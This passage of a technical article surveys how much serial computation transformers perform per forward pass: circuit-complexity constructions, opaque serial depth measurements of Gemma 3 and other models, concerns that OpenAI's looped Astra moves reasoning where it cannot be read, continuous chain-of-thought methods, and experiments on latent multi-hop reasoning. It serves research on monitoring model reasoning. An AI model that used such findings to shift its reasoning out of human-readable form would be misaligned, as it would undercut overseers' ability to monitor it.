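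A fixed number of layers can be enough when input length is limited. By the formula, 32 layers can handle any regular language up to length 64, provided they are wide enough for that language. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding.) The 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B would be enough for length 128, and the 96 of GPT-3 for about 4.2 million. These figures come from one construction, and other weights might handle longer inputs with the same depth.

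### Sixteen layers or a width of 840,000

Merrill and Sabharwal then measured how much depth and width trained transformers need. They used A5, the set of 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a sequence of these permutations, and at each position the model must give the product of all the permutations so far. Like tracking all 120 arrangements of the cups, this task is probably outside TC0.

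The models trained on 100 million sequences. One series had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and a width between 128 and 1,024. For each model, Merrill and Sabharwal recorded the last position n at which it was still at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best run for each size. They fitted one line to each series:

- d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers at width 512;
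- n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where w is the width with 6 layers.

For n = 100, the first line gives 4.8 × log₂ 100 − 15.8, or about 16 layers. The second gives log₂ w = (100 + 41.7)/7.2, or about 19.7, so the width is about 840,000. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the wide model would have about a million times as many weights as the deep one. Going from 100 permutations to 200 would take either about five more layers or roughly 15,000 times the width.

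The figure of 840,000 is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The line was fitted to only four widths, the largest of which was 1,024, where it puts the limit at about position 30. The depth series has seven depths, but some of its runs stopped at sequences of 128 permutations and the others at 512. Training on long sequences from the start did not work at all, so Merrill and Sabharwal began with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length. A different training method might have given different lines.

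They treat the second line as support for the theory and conclude that width must grow exponentially. Their theorem shows only that width must grow faster than any polynomial if TC0 and NC1 differ. The exponential rate comes from the fit.

The fitted line describes the solutions that training found at six layers, but a simple construction shows that six layers could manage with less width. If each layer merges three neighbouring products into one, five layers cover 3⁵ = 243 permutations. A table of all possible triples has 60³ = 216,000 entries, and a network with one hidden unit per entry can store it. The vectors passed between layers can be much narrower than that if attention can pick out exact positions. More generally, r layers need to merge about n^(1/r) products at a time, which takes a table of about 60^(n^(1/r)) entries. For a fixed r above 1, this grows faster than any polynomial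 but much more slowly than an exponential in n.

Trained models also needed fewer layers than the theory predicts. For 100 permutations, the formula gives 33 layers, twice as many as the fit, but the formula guarantees a correct answer every time, while the fit is for 95% accuracy. Each doubling of the number of permutations added a similar number of layers, 4.8 in the experiment and 4 in the construction.

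### Graphs that fit into one column

On some tasks, a transformer with moderate width doesn't need more layers as the input grows. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that receive a graph of n vertices as n tokens, each listing all the connections of one vertex. They proved that many graph problems need only a fixed number of layers if the width grows in proportion to n, or somewhat faster.

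One example is the task of telling whether a graph is a single ring of n vertices or two rings of n/2. The graph has only n edges, so attention can copy it into one column, where the small network finds the answer. Two attention layers are enough. In the general connectivity problem, a graph can have about n² edges, too many to fit in the column. Yehudai and colleagues sketch a solution that compresses each vertex's connections with a random projection, keeping enough information to give the right answer with high probability. The width then grows as n times a power of log n.

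This is consistent with the ceiling, even though connectivity is probably outside TC0 and the width is polynomial, because Yehudai and colleagues count only attention layers as depth and let the small network compute any function of its column. If connectivity is outside TC0, that network must become deeper as n grows. In a standard transformer it has a single hidden layer, so it could not do the serial work.

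For problems inside TC0, extra width does reduce the depth needed. A transformer can find short cycles by multiplying by the graph's adjacency matrix in each attention layer, so L layers count the walks of L steps between every two vertices. Finding cycles of a fixed length therefore takes a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to n. Yehudai and colleagues also proved, without relying on a conjecture, that finding pairs of vertices with edges in both directions requires width × depth × heads × bits to grow at least in proportion to n. In that bound, doubling the depth has no more effect than doubling the width.

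Other graph problems need more width. A width of about n^(2 − 1/k) is enough to count the copies of a pattern with k vertices. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth needs a width close to n² to check whether given fragments form a route that uses every edge once. A width of n² is enough to fit any graph into a single column.

Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. All the models reached similar accuracy at deciding whether graphs with 100 vertices were connected, and the shallow ones trained and ran much faster. The accuracy is an average over generated graphs, some of which may be easy. For example, a graph with an isolated vertex is disconnected, and a model can detect this without searching for a path.

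### One long chain or many short ones

Another way to add width is to sample many chains of thought separately and take a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with writing one longer chain. The model's task is to decide which of two target vertices in a graph is connected to a starting vertex.

A single chain of polynomial length can solve the task, because the model can write out a search of the graph. If TC0 does not contain all of L, voting over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than random guessing. Each short chain fits into a TC0 circuit, the circuits can run in parallel, and the vote adds only one MAJORITY gate, so the whole procedure is still in TC0.

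This proves that the number of short chains must grow faster than any polynomial. To get an exponential gap, Mirtaheri and colleagues had to simplify the model by assuming that each step of the chain can only look up the neighbours of a vertex it has already found. They acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers obey this restriction. Their graphs have a series of d junctions, with two paths from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l. A search with slightly more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds when d is large. With noticeably fewer than 1.5ld steps, a search is barely better than guessing, and the number of searches needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with d.

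They then trained four-layer transformers on similar graphs that also had dead ends. Models trained on full searches, including wrong turns, solved graphs of depth 5 perfectly, while models trained only on the shortest path found a valid path in 0.0% of cases. The shortest-path models could not identify the short branch at a junction, and across depths their success rate matched random choice, which is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) at depth d. At depth 5 that is one in 768, so about 2,300 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one success. At depth 10 it would take about 2.4 million.

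The shortest-path chains contained every step needed to justify the answer. Because they left out the search, the model had to look further ahead in each forward pass than it could. Mirtaheri and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on direct paths, which were not always the shortest, by repeatedly retraining it on its own correct chains. On graphs of depth 3, the share of its paths that were valid rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains became longer.

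Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, and with shorter chains, voting over several samples hardly helped. Once the chains were long enough, extra samples raised accuracy, and at some point they raised it more than using the same compute for longer chains.

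## How much serial computation fits in one forward pass of a current model?

The number of layers is only a rough measure of a model's depth, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. A normalization step may or may not count, and an attention layer does more sequential work than a plain weighted sum. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a finer measure that avoids this problem. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model these points are the tokens, so the count covers a single forward pass and restarts with each new token.

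### Counting elementary steps

The measure treats the network as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The number of steps is the number of gates on the longest path. Summing four numbers takes log₂ 4 = 2 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

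- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by their weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by their weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Having eight units in each layer instead of four would add one step to each sum, raising the total to 11. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it from 9 to 13.

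Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one, so it needs a limit on size. Without a limit, the shallowest circuit could be a lookup table with an entry for every possible input. The table's depth depends only on the number of inputs, so a model that repeated its computation a million times could count as no deeper than the table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of model parameters, which excludes the table because its size is exponential.

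The limit makes little difference for current transformers. At its maximum text length, Gemma 3 1B takes in 32,768 vectors of 1,152 numbers each, or about 38 million numbers. A lookup table for that many inputs would be far deeper than the network.

### Gemma 3

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues broke Gemma 3's operations into gates and counted the longest path by hand. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the text, and logarithms are rounded up.

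| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

A longer text adds very little depth. For the 27B model, going from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the count from 11,322 + 20 × 10 = 11,522 steps to 11,322 + 20 × 17 = 11,662, an increase of 140 steps, or about 1%. Only ten of the 62 layers attend to the whole text, while the others attend to a fixed window of recent tokens. Each of those ten layers computes two sums over all T tokens, one to normalize the attention weights and one to combine the vectors, which gives the 20 log₂ T term.

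Extra width also adds little depth. Doubling the size of the vectors and of the small network in each layer adds 8 steps to the layer's existing 185 or so, while adding another layer adds about 185.

Each of these 11,662 steps is too small to count as a step of reasoning. The bound depends only on the architecture, so a Gemma with random weights would have the same bound as the trained model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that computes it without any trained weights. The bound limits what a model could compute in one pass, but it does not show what the model has learned to compute.

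They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the units in a layer. The result was 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B (the program's figures are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand). They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the one they tested had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens. It also had fewer steps per layer, 146 against Gemma's 235, but part of that difference comes from its narrower layers and shorter text.

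### A fixed limit on circuit size

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, revised the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They point out that "polynomial size" has a clear meaning only for a family of ever larger networks, so they allow at most 10²⁶ gates instead. They also let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply two values by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU. Under the original rules, this takes three steps.

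These gates and a more careful arrangement of the circuit lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) attributes to the researcher Fabien Roger a count of only about 400 serial operations for a pass through the much larger GPT-3, or roughly four per layer. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if the operations were counted by the same rules.

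The result also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if its meaning comes from training on human text or similar material, even if later training has made the model's reasoning hard to follow. If a model is trained to reason in newly invented symbols, they count the whole chain as unreadable, although the model still writes one symbol per pass.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, their count is roughly

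L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. The total rises to 8,700 if the text is twice as long, to 9,000 if the model is twice as wide, and to 17,200 if it has twice as many layers.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth across open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for any one token). If developers increase active parameters with the square root of training compute, as a well-known scaling rule recommends, depth grows with the eighth root of compute. At the recent rate of five times more compute per year, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. None of the open models that write their reasoning had a depth above 17,000.

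DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one exception to the link with layers. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalization procedures of about 100 steps each, which adds about 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 steps. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can hardly do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the model's high figure to a flaw in their definition.

### OpenAI's Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was a looped transformer. Such a model sends each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next one (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Researchers worried that more of the reasoning would happen where nobody could read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the company's frontier models, including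 Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If so, the serial computation in one pass has grown far less than the amount of reasoning models write. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives only a ratio. A factor of two is also substantial, equal to three or four years of growth at the rate above. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

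Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors, objected that Astra's number of loops might be a setting that is low now but easy to raise. The post on Astra's architecture quotes this objection and one from the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Experts in circuit complexity had told Irving that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. The constructions with log n layers support this, since a few dozen layers can already track a state through about a hundred updates.

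### More positions or more steps

Developers can give a model extra computation before its answer without having it write out any reasoning. The simplest way is to add filler tokens, such as the row of dots described earlier, or pause tokens that the model learns to use in training. These tokens add width to the computation but almost no depth.

In *DART*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the GSM8K word problems with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The model got 32.5% right when trained to answer directly and 32.1% with pause tokens, so the extra positions did not help.

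Their own method, DART, adds 20 identical "silent thought" tokens after the question. In training, the model practises both writing out the steps and answering straight after the 20 tokens. An extra training objective pushes its hidden vectors at the last token before the answer to match at every layer in both cases. Some additional weights help with this, and developers can merge them into the network afterwards.

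DART raised accuracy to 42.6%. It reached only 33.7% without the objective that matches the hidden vectors, and 36.8% with that objective but without the 20 extra tokens. The extra tokens therefore helped mainly when the written steps guided their training. The direct model and DART have almost the same depth, so the ten-point difference between them comes from what they learned and can't be seen from a bound on depth.

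Other methods add serial steps. Instead of choosing a token, Coconut (2024) feeds the hidden vector at the top of the last column back into the bottom layer as the next input. The model can repeat this many times before it answers. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) feeds back six such vectors, so the longest path runs through the network about seven times. Like DART, CODI learns by matching its hidden vectors just before the answer to those of a model that has written the steps.

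With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1% for written chain-of-thought and 19.1% for direct answers. Jiang and colleagues compared all these methods on Llama-3.2-1B, using Shen and colleagues' accuracy figure for CODI.

| Method | Extra computation | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 32.5% | 36 ms |
| Pause tokens | Side by side | 32.1% | 37 ms |
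| DART | Side by side | 42.6% | 37 ms |
| Coconut | In sequence | 50.6% | 390 ms |
| CODI | In sequence | 55.6% | 143 ms |
| Written chain of thought | In sequence | 58.8% | 425 ms |

DART and CODI make the fairest comparison, because both match hidden vectors at the same point. CODI, which computes six vectors in sequence, scored 13 points higher than DART, which computes 20 positions in parallel, but took almost four times as long. CODI also trained more than twice as many parameters, so the added depth may not explain the whole gap.

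Some tasks need little extra depth. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, the model trained on answers alone scored 94.0%, compared with 98.8% with a written chain of thought and 99.4% with DART.

Coconut and CODI replace the written chain with a chain of vectors rather than compressing it into one pass. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, the depth grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Sheffield and colleagues note that training a model to drop its written steps altogether, by contrast, leaves the depth of the forward pass unchanged.

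Looping layers also adds serial steps. A 60-layer block that runs twice is about as deep as a 120-layer stack but has half as many weights. According to the post on Astra's architecture, the deepest published looped model, Huginn, can run up to 64 loops per token. Kahn reports that looped models can match standard ones with 50–90% less computing, but does not name the studies behind this figure. Running a block twice takes about twice as much computing, so any saving must come from something else, such as using a smaller model.

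In an ordinary looped model, the number of loops limits the depth between two tokens. Sheffield and colleagues describe a variant without this limit, in which early loops on a new token can use what late loops computed for previous tokens. The unreadable path of computation can then continue through the whole text. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, deliberately creates such a path by passing a hidden state from each token to the next, in addition to writing ordinary tokens. Across 1,000 tokens, the unreadable path could be about 1,000 times as long as in a single pass.

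Passing a hidden state along does not always add this much depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, also updates a hidden state at every token, but a parallel circuit can compute the same function as Mamba with only moderately more depth than a transformer. The measure counts the depth of the shallowest circuit, even if the model runs one token at a time in practice.

### Three matrices, then four

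GSM8K problems usually take only a few steps, so they are a weak test of whether a chain of vectors can replace a long written chain. *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning* tests models on multiplying a sequence of 2 × 2 matrices of small whole numbers, where each extra matrix adds another product to compute. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B after training on 400,000 examples with each method.

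| Method | Three matrices | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 97.2% | 60.5% |
| CODI | 23.5% | 0% |
| Coconut | 5.7% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 6.2% | 0% |

On GSM8K, the same experimenters had found that CODI scored 52.4%, only about three points below the written chain's 55.3%. On three matrices it was far behind the written chain, and on four it failed completely. A model trained to match the same hidden vectors but answer without any extra steps scored 21.8% on three matrices, so CODI's additional serial steps added less than two points there.

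The experiment covers only two lengths and two small models, and the written chain's score also fell 37 points with the fourth matrix. With the other model, GPT-2, both CODI and Coconut scored 0% even on three matrices, while the written chain scored 92.2%.

The paper attributes these failures to training. CODI receives guidance from the written chain only at the token just before the answer, so its training doesn't specify what the earlier vectors should contain. Coconut replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. A longer chain needs more stages, and the guidance for earlier steps weakens as training goes on, so errors build up. Feeding vectors back gives a model more depth, but these training methods did not teach it to use that depth for repeated matrix multiplication.

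## How many reasoning steps do language models take without writing them down?

Coconut and CODI need special training to reason without written steps. Even without such training, ordinary language models can answer some questions that take more than one step. Much of the research on this uses two-step factual questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The first step, or hop, leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts, though the question never names him.

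To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model that writes its reasoning can write "John Lennon" and look up his spouse in a later forward pass, but a model that answers directly has to do both lookups in one pass, in the right order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why the order could be a problem. Earlier work suggests that a transformer stores a fact mostly in the feedforward networks of a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about "Imagine" is in layer 10 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 20, the second lookup can use the result of the first. If their positions are reversed, the model identifies Lennon only after it has passed the layer that stores his marriage.

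### Finding the bridge inside the network

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each reasoning step separately in Meta's Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge between the two steps is Stevie Wonder.

To detect the first step, they took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and translated it into probabilities for words. They checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more probable there than in the same prompt with a different song, such as "Thriller". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct name was more probable in up to 71% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

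To test the second step, they altered the network's internal state to strengthen its recall of Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this brought the model's predictions closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both effects appeared in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects that occurred in 70% and 60% of cases would coincide about as often (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). The evidence varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models showed the first step more clearly, but not the second.

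Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a more flexible way to read the vectors. They copied a vector into a second prompt of short descriptions of well-known people, places and companies, and let the model continue the text. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector must have contained information about him.

The experiments covered six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions that the models answered correctly, the vector at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" revealed the bridge in 46–75% of cases. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first became readable around layer 9 on average, and the final answer became readable around layer 13 or 14, at the last token of the prompt. We would expect this order if the model looked up one fact after the other.

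Anthropic has found similar evidence in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how the model's internal features influenced one another and found both genuine two-step circuits and shortcut circuits.

### When the second lookup comes too late

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that the models got wrong even though they could answer each step separately. The bridge was still readable in 41–78% of these cases, so the first lookup had often succeeded. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared around layer 12 instead of layer 9, which left fewer layers for the second lookup. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions than on successful ones.

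Biran and colleagues used a method they call back-patching to test whether the models were running out of suitable layers. They recorded a vector at a later layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer. A vector moved from layer 20 to layer 10, for example, passes through the layers in between a second time and can use facts stored there. Back-patching adds serial depth without changing any weights, much as a looped model does.

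Back-patching could correct 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position of the vector. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some successes may have been luck. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because they had no way to choose the right pair in advance. Still, the result suggests that many failures happened because of where the facts were stored, not because the model lacked them.

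### Yoko Ono without John Lennon

A correct answer does not prove that the model took two steps. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many texts, so a model can learn to associate them directly. It might also guess the name of a famous spouse.

Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases with two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". Neither contains enough information to identify the person, so if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, they dropped the question for that model. For Llama 3 70B, this removed 11,686 of 82,020 questions, or 14%. The share of such cases among the model's correct answers was probably higher, because the total includes questions it could not answer.

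Removing direct shortcuts cut models' performance by nearly a factor of three in a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, according to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). On the questions prone to shortcuts, the models had typically not formed any internal representation of the bridge.

Models can also rely on shortcuts when they answer arithmetic questions directly. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which models often treated operations, even subtraction, as if their order did not matter. This worked when the problems followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

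Filtering cannot remove every shortcut, because it is very hard to search all of a large model's training text. One alternative is to ask questions that combine facts people rarely write about together. Redwood Research published a test in which models had to directly answer questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

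| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

These scores suggest that large models can sometimes combine three facts without writing anything down, but that each extra step substantially lowers their accuracy. Neither model is its developer's newest, so current frontier models may score differently. Newer models are not always better at this, since Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5.

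### Invented people

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of two linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on these facts and then asked them questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-step question, both with written reasoning and with a direct answer, so that the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the two separate facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

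On the 243 held-out sets, the models could recall the individual facts and did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they answered directly. In the two models whose answer probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure, the right city was hardly more probable than a city taken from another question.

The order in which the layers store the facts cannot fully explain this failure. If the facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but the direct answers stayed close to chance. This training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which could itself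 have lowered accuracy.

They then also trained the model's vector at layer 10 to match the bridge. This worked for the people in the practice questions but not for new ones.

The same models could combine facts under other conditions. Llama 3 8B had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document, although in that case it may have linked Russ directly to Showing. It also had some success when both facts were in the prompt, along with ten unrelated sets of facts. However, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises.

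The clearest success came from combining one invented fact with one real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 63 types of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. That is roughly a third of the 64% or so it would have answered if it had always combined the facts it could recall. No training text could have contained these combinations, so the model must have taken both steps internally.

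### An answer is not yet an input

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models failed with two invented facts but succeeded with one because the bridge between the facts has to play two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Inside the network, the vectors for these two roles can be quite different. Writing the name down converts one into the other, because the output token becomes the next input.

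Later experiments support this explanation. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a trivial task to the training data, in which the model receives the name of a bridge entity and has to return the same name. In small artificial settings, this was enough for models to combine facts they had learned only separately. The task forces the network to connect the input and output forms of each name, without adding any new facts.

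*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced the problem to a mismatch between layers. In the failed cases, the lower layers correctly formed the bridge, but the upper layers had learned mainly to output it rather than use it for another lookup. Training the model in a more recurrent way, so that it could reuse the same reasoning circuits, substantially improved the results.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) changed how training stores a new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning stores it as an answer to produce, but the second step needs it in the form of an entity. When training stored new facts in the form of entities, models combined them more often than they combined facts they already knew. The failure with invented facts therefore seems to come largely from training, and it does not show that one forward pass is too short for two lookups.

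### Very long training

Small transformers trained from scratch can learn to combine facts, but it can take a long time. In experiments by Boshi Wang and colleagues in 2024, models first memorized the answers to their training questions. They learned to answer new two-step questions only after a long period in which further training seemed to achieve little, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Pan and colleagues explain that a circuit that combines the facts gradually replaced the one that had memorized the answers, partly because training favoured the more efficient circuit.

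The change came sooner when the training data contained more two-step questions for each basic fact. Pan and colleagues cite work by Abramov and colleagues suggesting that ordinary text often combines facts too rarely to trigger it, although adding artificial combinations can help. Even after grokking, the models did not generalize to out-of-distribution questions, such as those about facts they had seen only in isolation.

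### Ten times more data for each step

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder learning becomes as the number of steps grows. They invented 500 people in five groups of 100 and gave each person 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor", to people in the next group. They then trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on all these facts and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions used combinations not in the training data.

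The table shows the smallest training set, of the sizes tested, that gave more than 80% accuracy. In the last column, the model was trained first on questions with fewer steps.

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed after easier practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Each extra step took about ten times as many questions. This factor is approximate because Yao and colleagues did not test fewer than 20,000 questions for two steps. With half the listed number of questions, accuracy was 4.9% for three steps and 6.3% for four, so doubling the data took the model from almost complete failure to success. A version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text needed the same amounts.

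Questions with more steps need more training data mostly because they allow more combinations of relations. With 20 relations, a two-step question about one person can be formed in 20² = 400 ways, and a four-step one in 20⁴ = 160,000. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-step questions from just 20,000 examples. It still had to look up four facts, but it had far fewer combinations to learn. In a smaller dataset with ten relations, adding a third step multiplied the data needed by five, and adding a fourth multiplied it by four.

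The order of training also mattered. Training first on 132,000 easier questions, two-step and then three-step, cut the number of four-step questions needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the same easier questions into the training data from the start helped only a little.

### One more layer for each step

To see how the successful four-step model worked, Yao and colleagues then replaced its vectors, layer by layer, with vectors from questions that differed in one of the people in the chain. Changing the first person had the greatest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. The effects of changing the third and fourth people appeared in later layers. The model was looking up one person after another, all at the last token of the prompt.

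To show how many layers this takes, the table gives the accuracy of shallower models trained on the smaller dataset, which has enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To pass 90%, the models needed three layers for two steps, four for three and five for four. Each extra step therefore took about one more layer, but several times as much training data. Data was the tighter constraint in these experiments, since a 12-layer model had more than enough depth for four steps but learned them only with very large amounts of training data.

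Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of steps, at least for some sets of relations. The proof assumes that the person named in the question does not affect where the model attends. Under this assumption, k steps need at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits per value, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads. For GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore does not rule out a single layer handling up to about 1.2 million steps, so the evidence for one layer per step comes from the experiments.

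## Can training move a written procedure into the weights?

Most of the models in those experiments learned to combine facts by training on questions and answers alone. In arithmetic, a model can also learn from a written procedure, such as the steps of long multiplication. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to carry out such steps without writing them down. These methods differ mainly in how much of the written reasoning the model receives, and in what form.

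### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng and colleagues' 2023 method starts with a teacher, a model that already writes out its reasoning. As the teacher writes, each of its layers produces one vector per token. The method trains a second network to produce a sample of these vectors from the question alone. Work that the teacher spread across many tokens would then happen from layer to layer, which Deng and colleagues call reasoning "vertically".

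The sample contains one vector from each layer, taken along a diagonal of the grid. For a product of two four-digit numbers, the teacher writes about 47 tokens of reasoning. With 12 layers, the diagonal runs from layer 1 at token 1, through layer 2 at token 5 and layer 3 at token 9, to layer 12 at token 47. Each higher layer therefore has to predict a state that depends on more of the reasoning.

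Training has three stages:

1. Deng and colleagues insert the teacher's vectors into a student model, just after the question, and train the student to give the answer from them.
2. They train another network, the emulator, to predict the same vectors from the question, by minimizing the squared distance between its predictions and the teacher's vectors.
3. They feed the emulator's predictions to the student and train the two together on final answers. The internal states can now drift away from the teacher's if that improves the answers.

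The second stage is harder when there are several correct ways to write the steps. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. The emulator can't predict which, and the average of the two states matches neither. For word problems, the emulator therefore predicts a separate vector for each token the teacher might have written, along with that token's probability.

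GPT-2 Medium got 2% of five-digit products right when trained on answers alone and 96% with this method. With the same method, GPT-2 Small got 97% of four-digit products right but only 10% of five-digit ones. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-2 Medium reached 22%, compared with 17% when answering directly and 44% when writing out its steps. To supply the data the method needed, Deng and colleagues generated about 808,000 multiplication problems and had GPT-4 write some 400,000 word problems. Answers took longer than an ordinary direct model's because the emulator had to run as well as the student.

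### Removing the steps one token at a time

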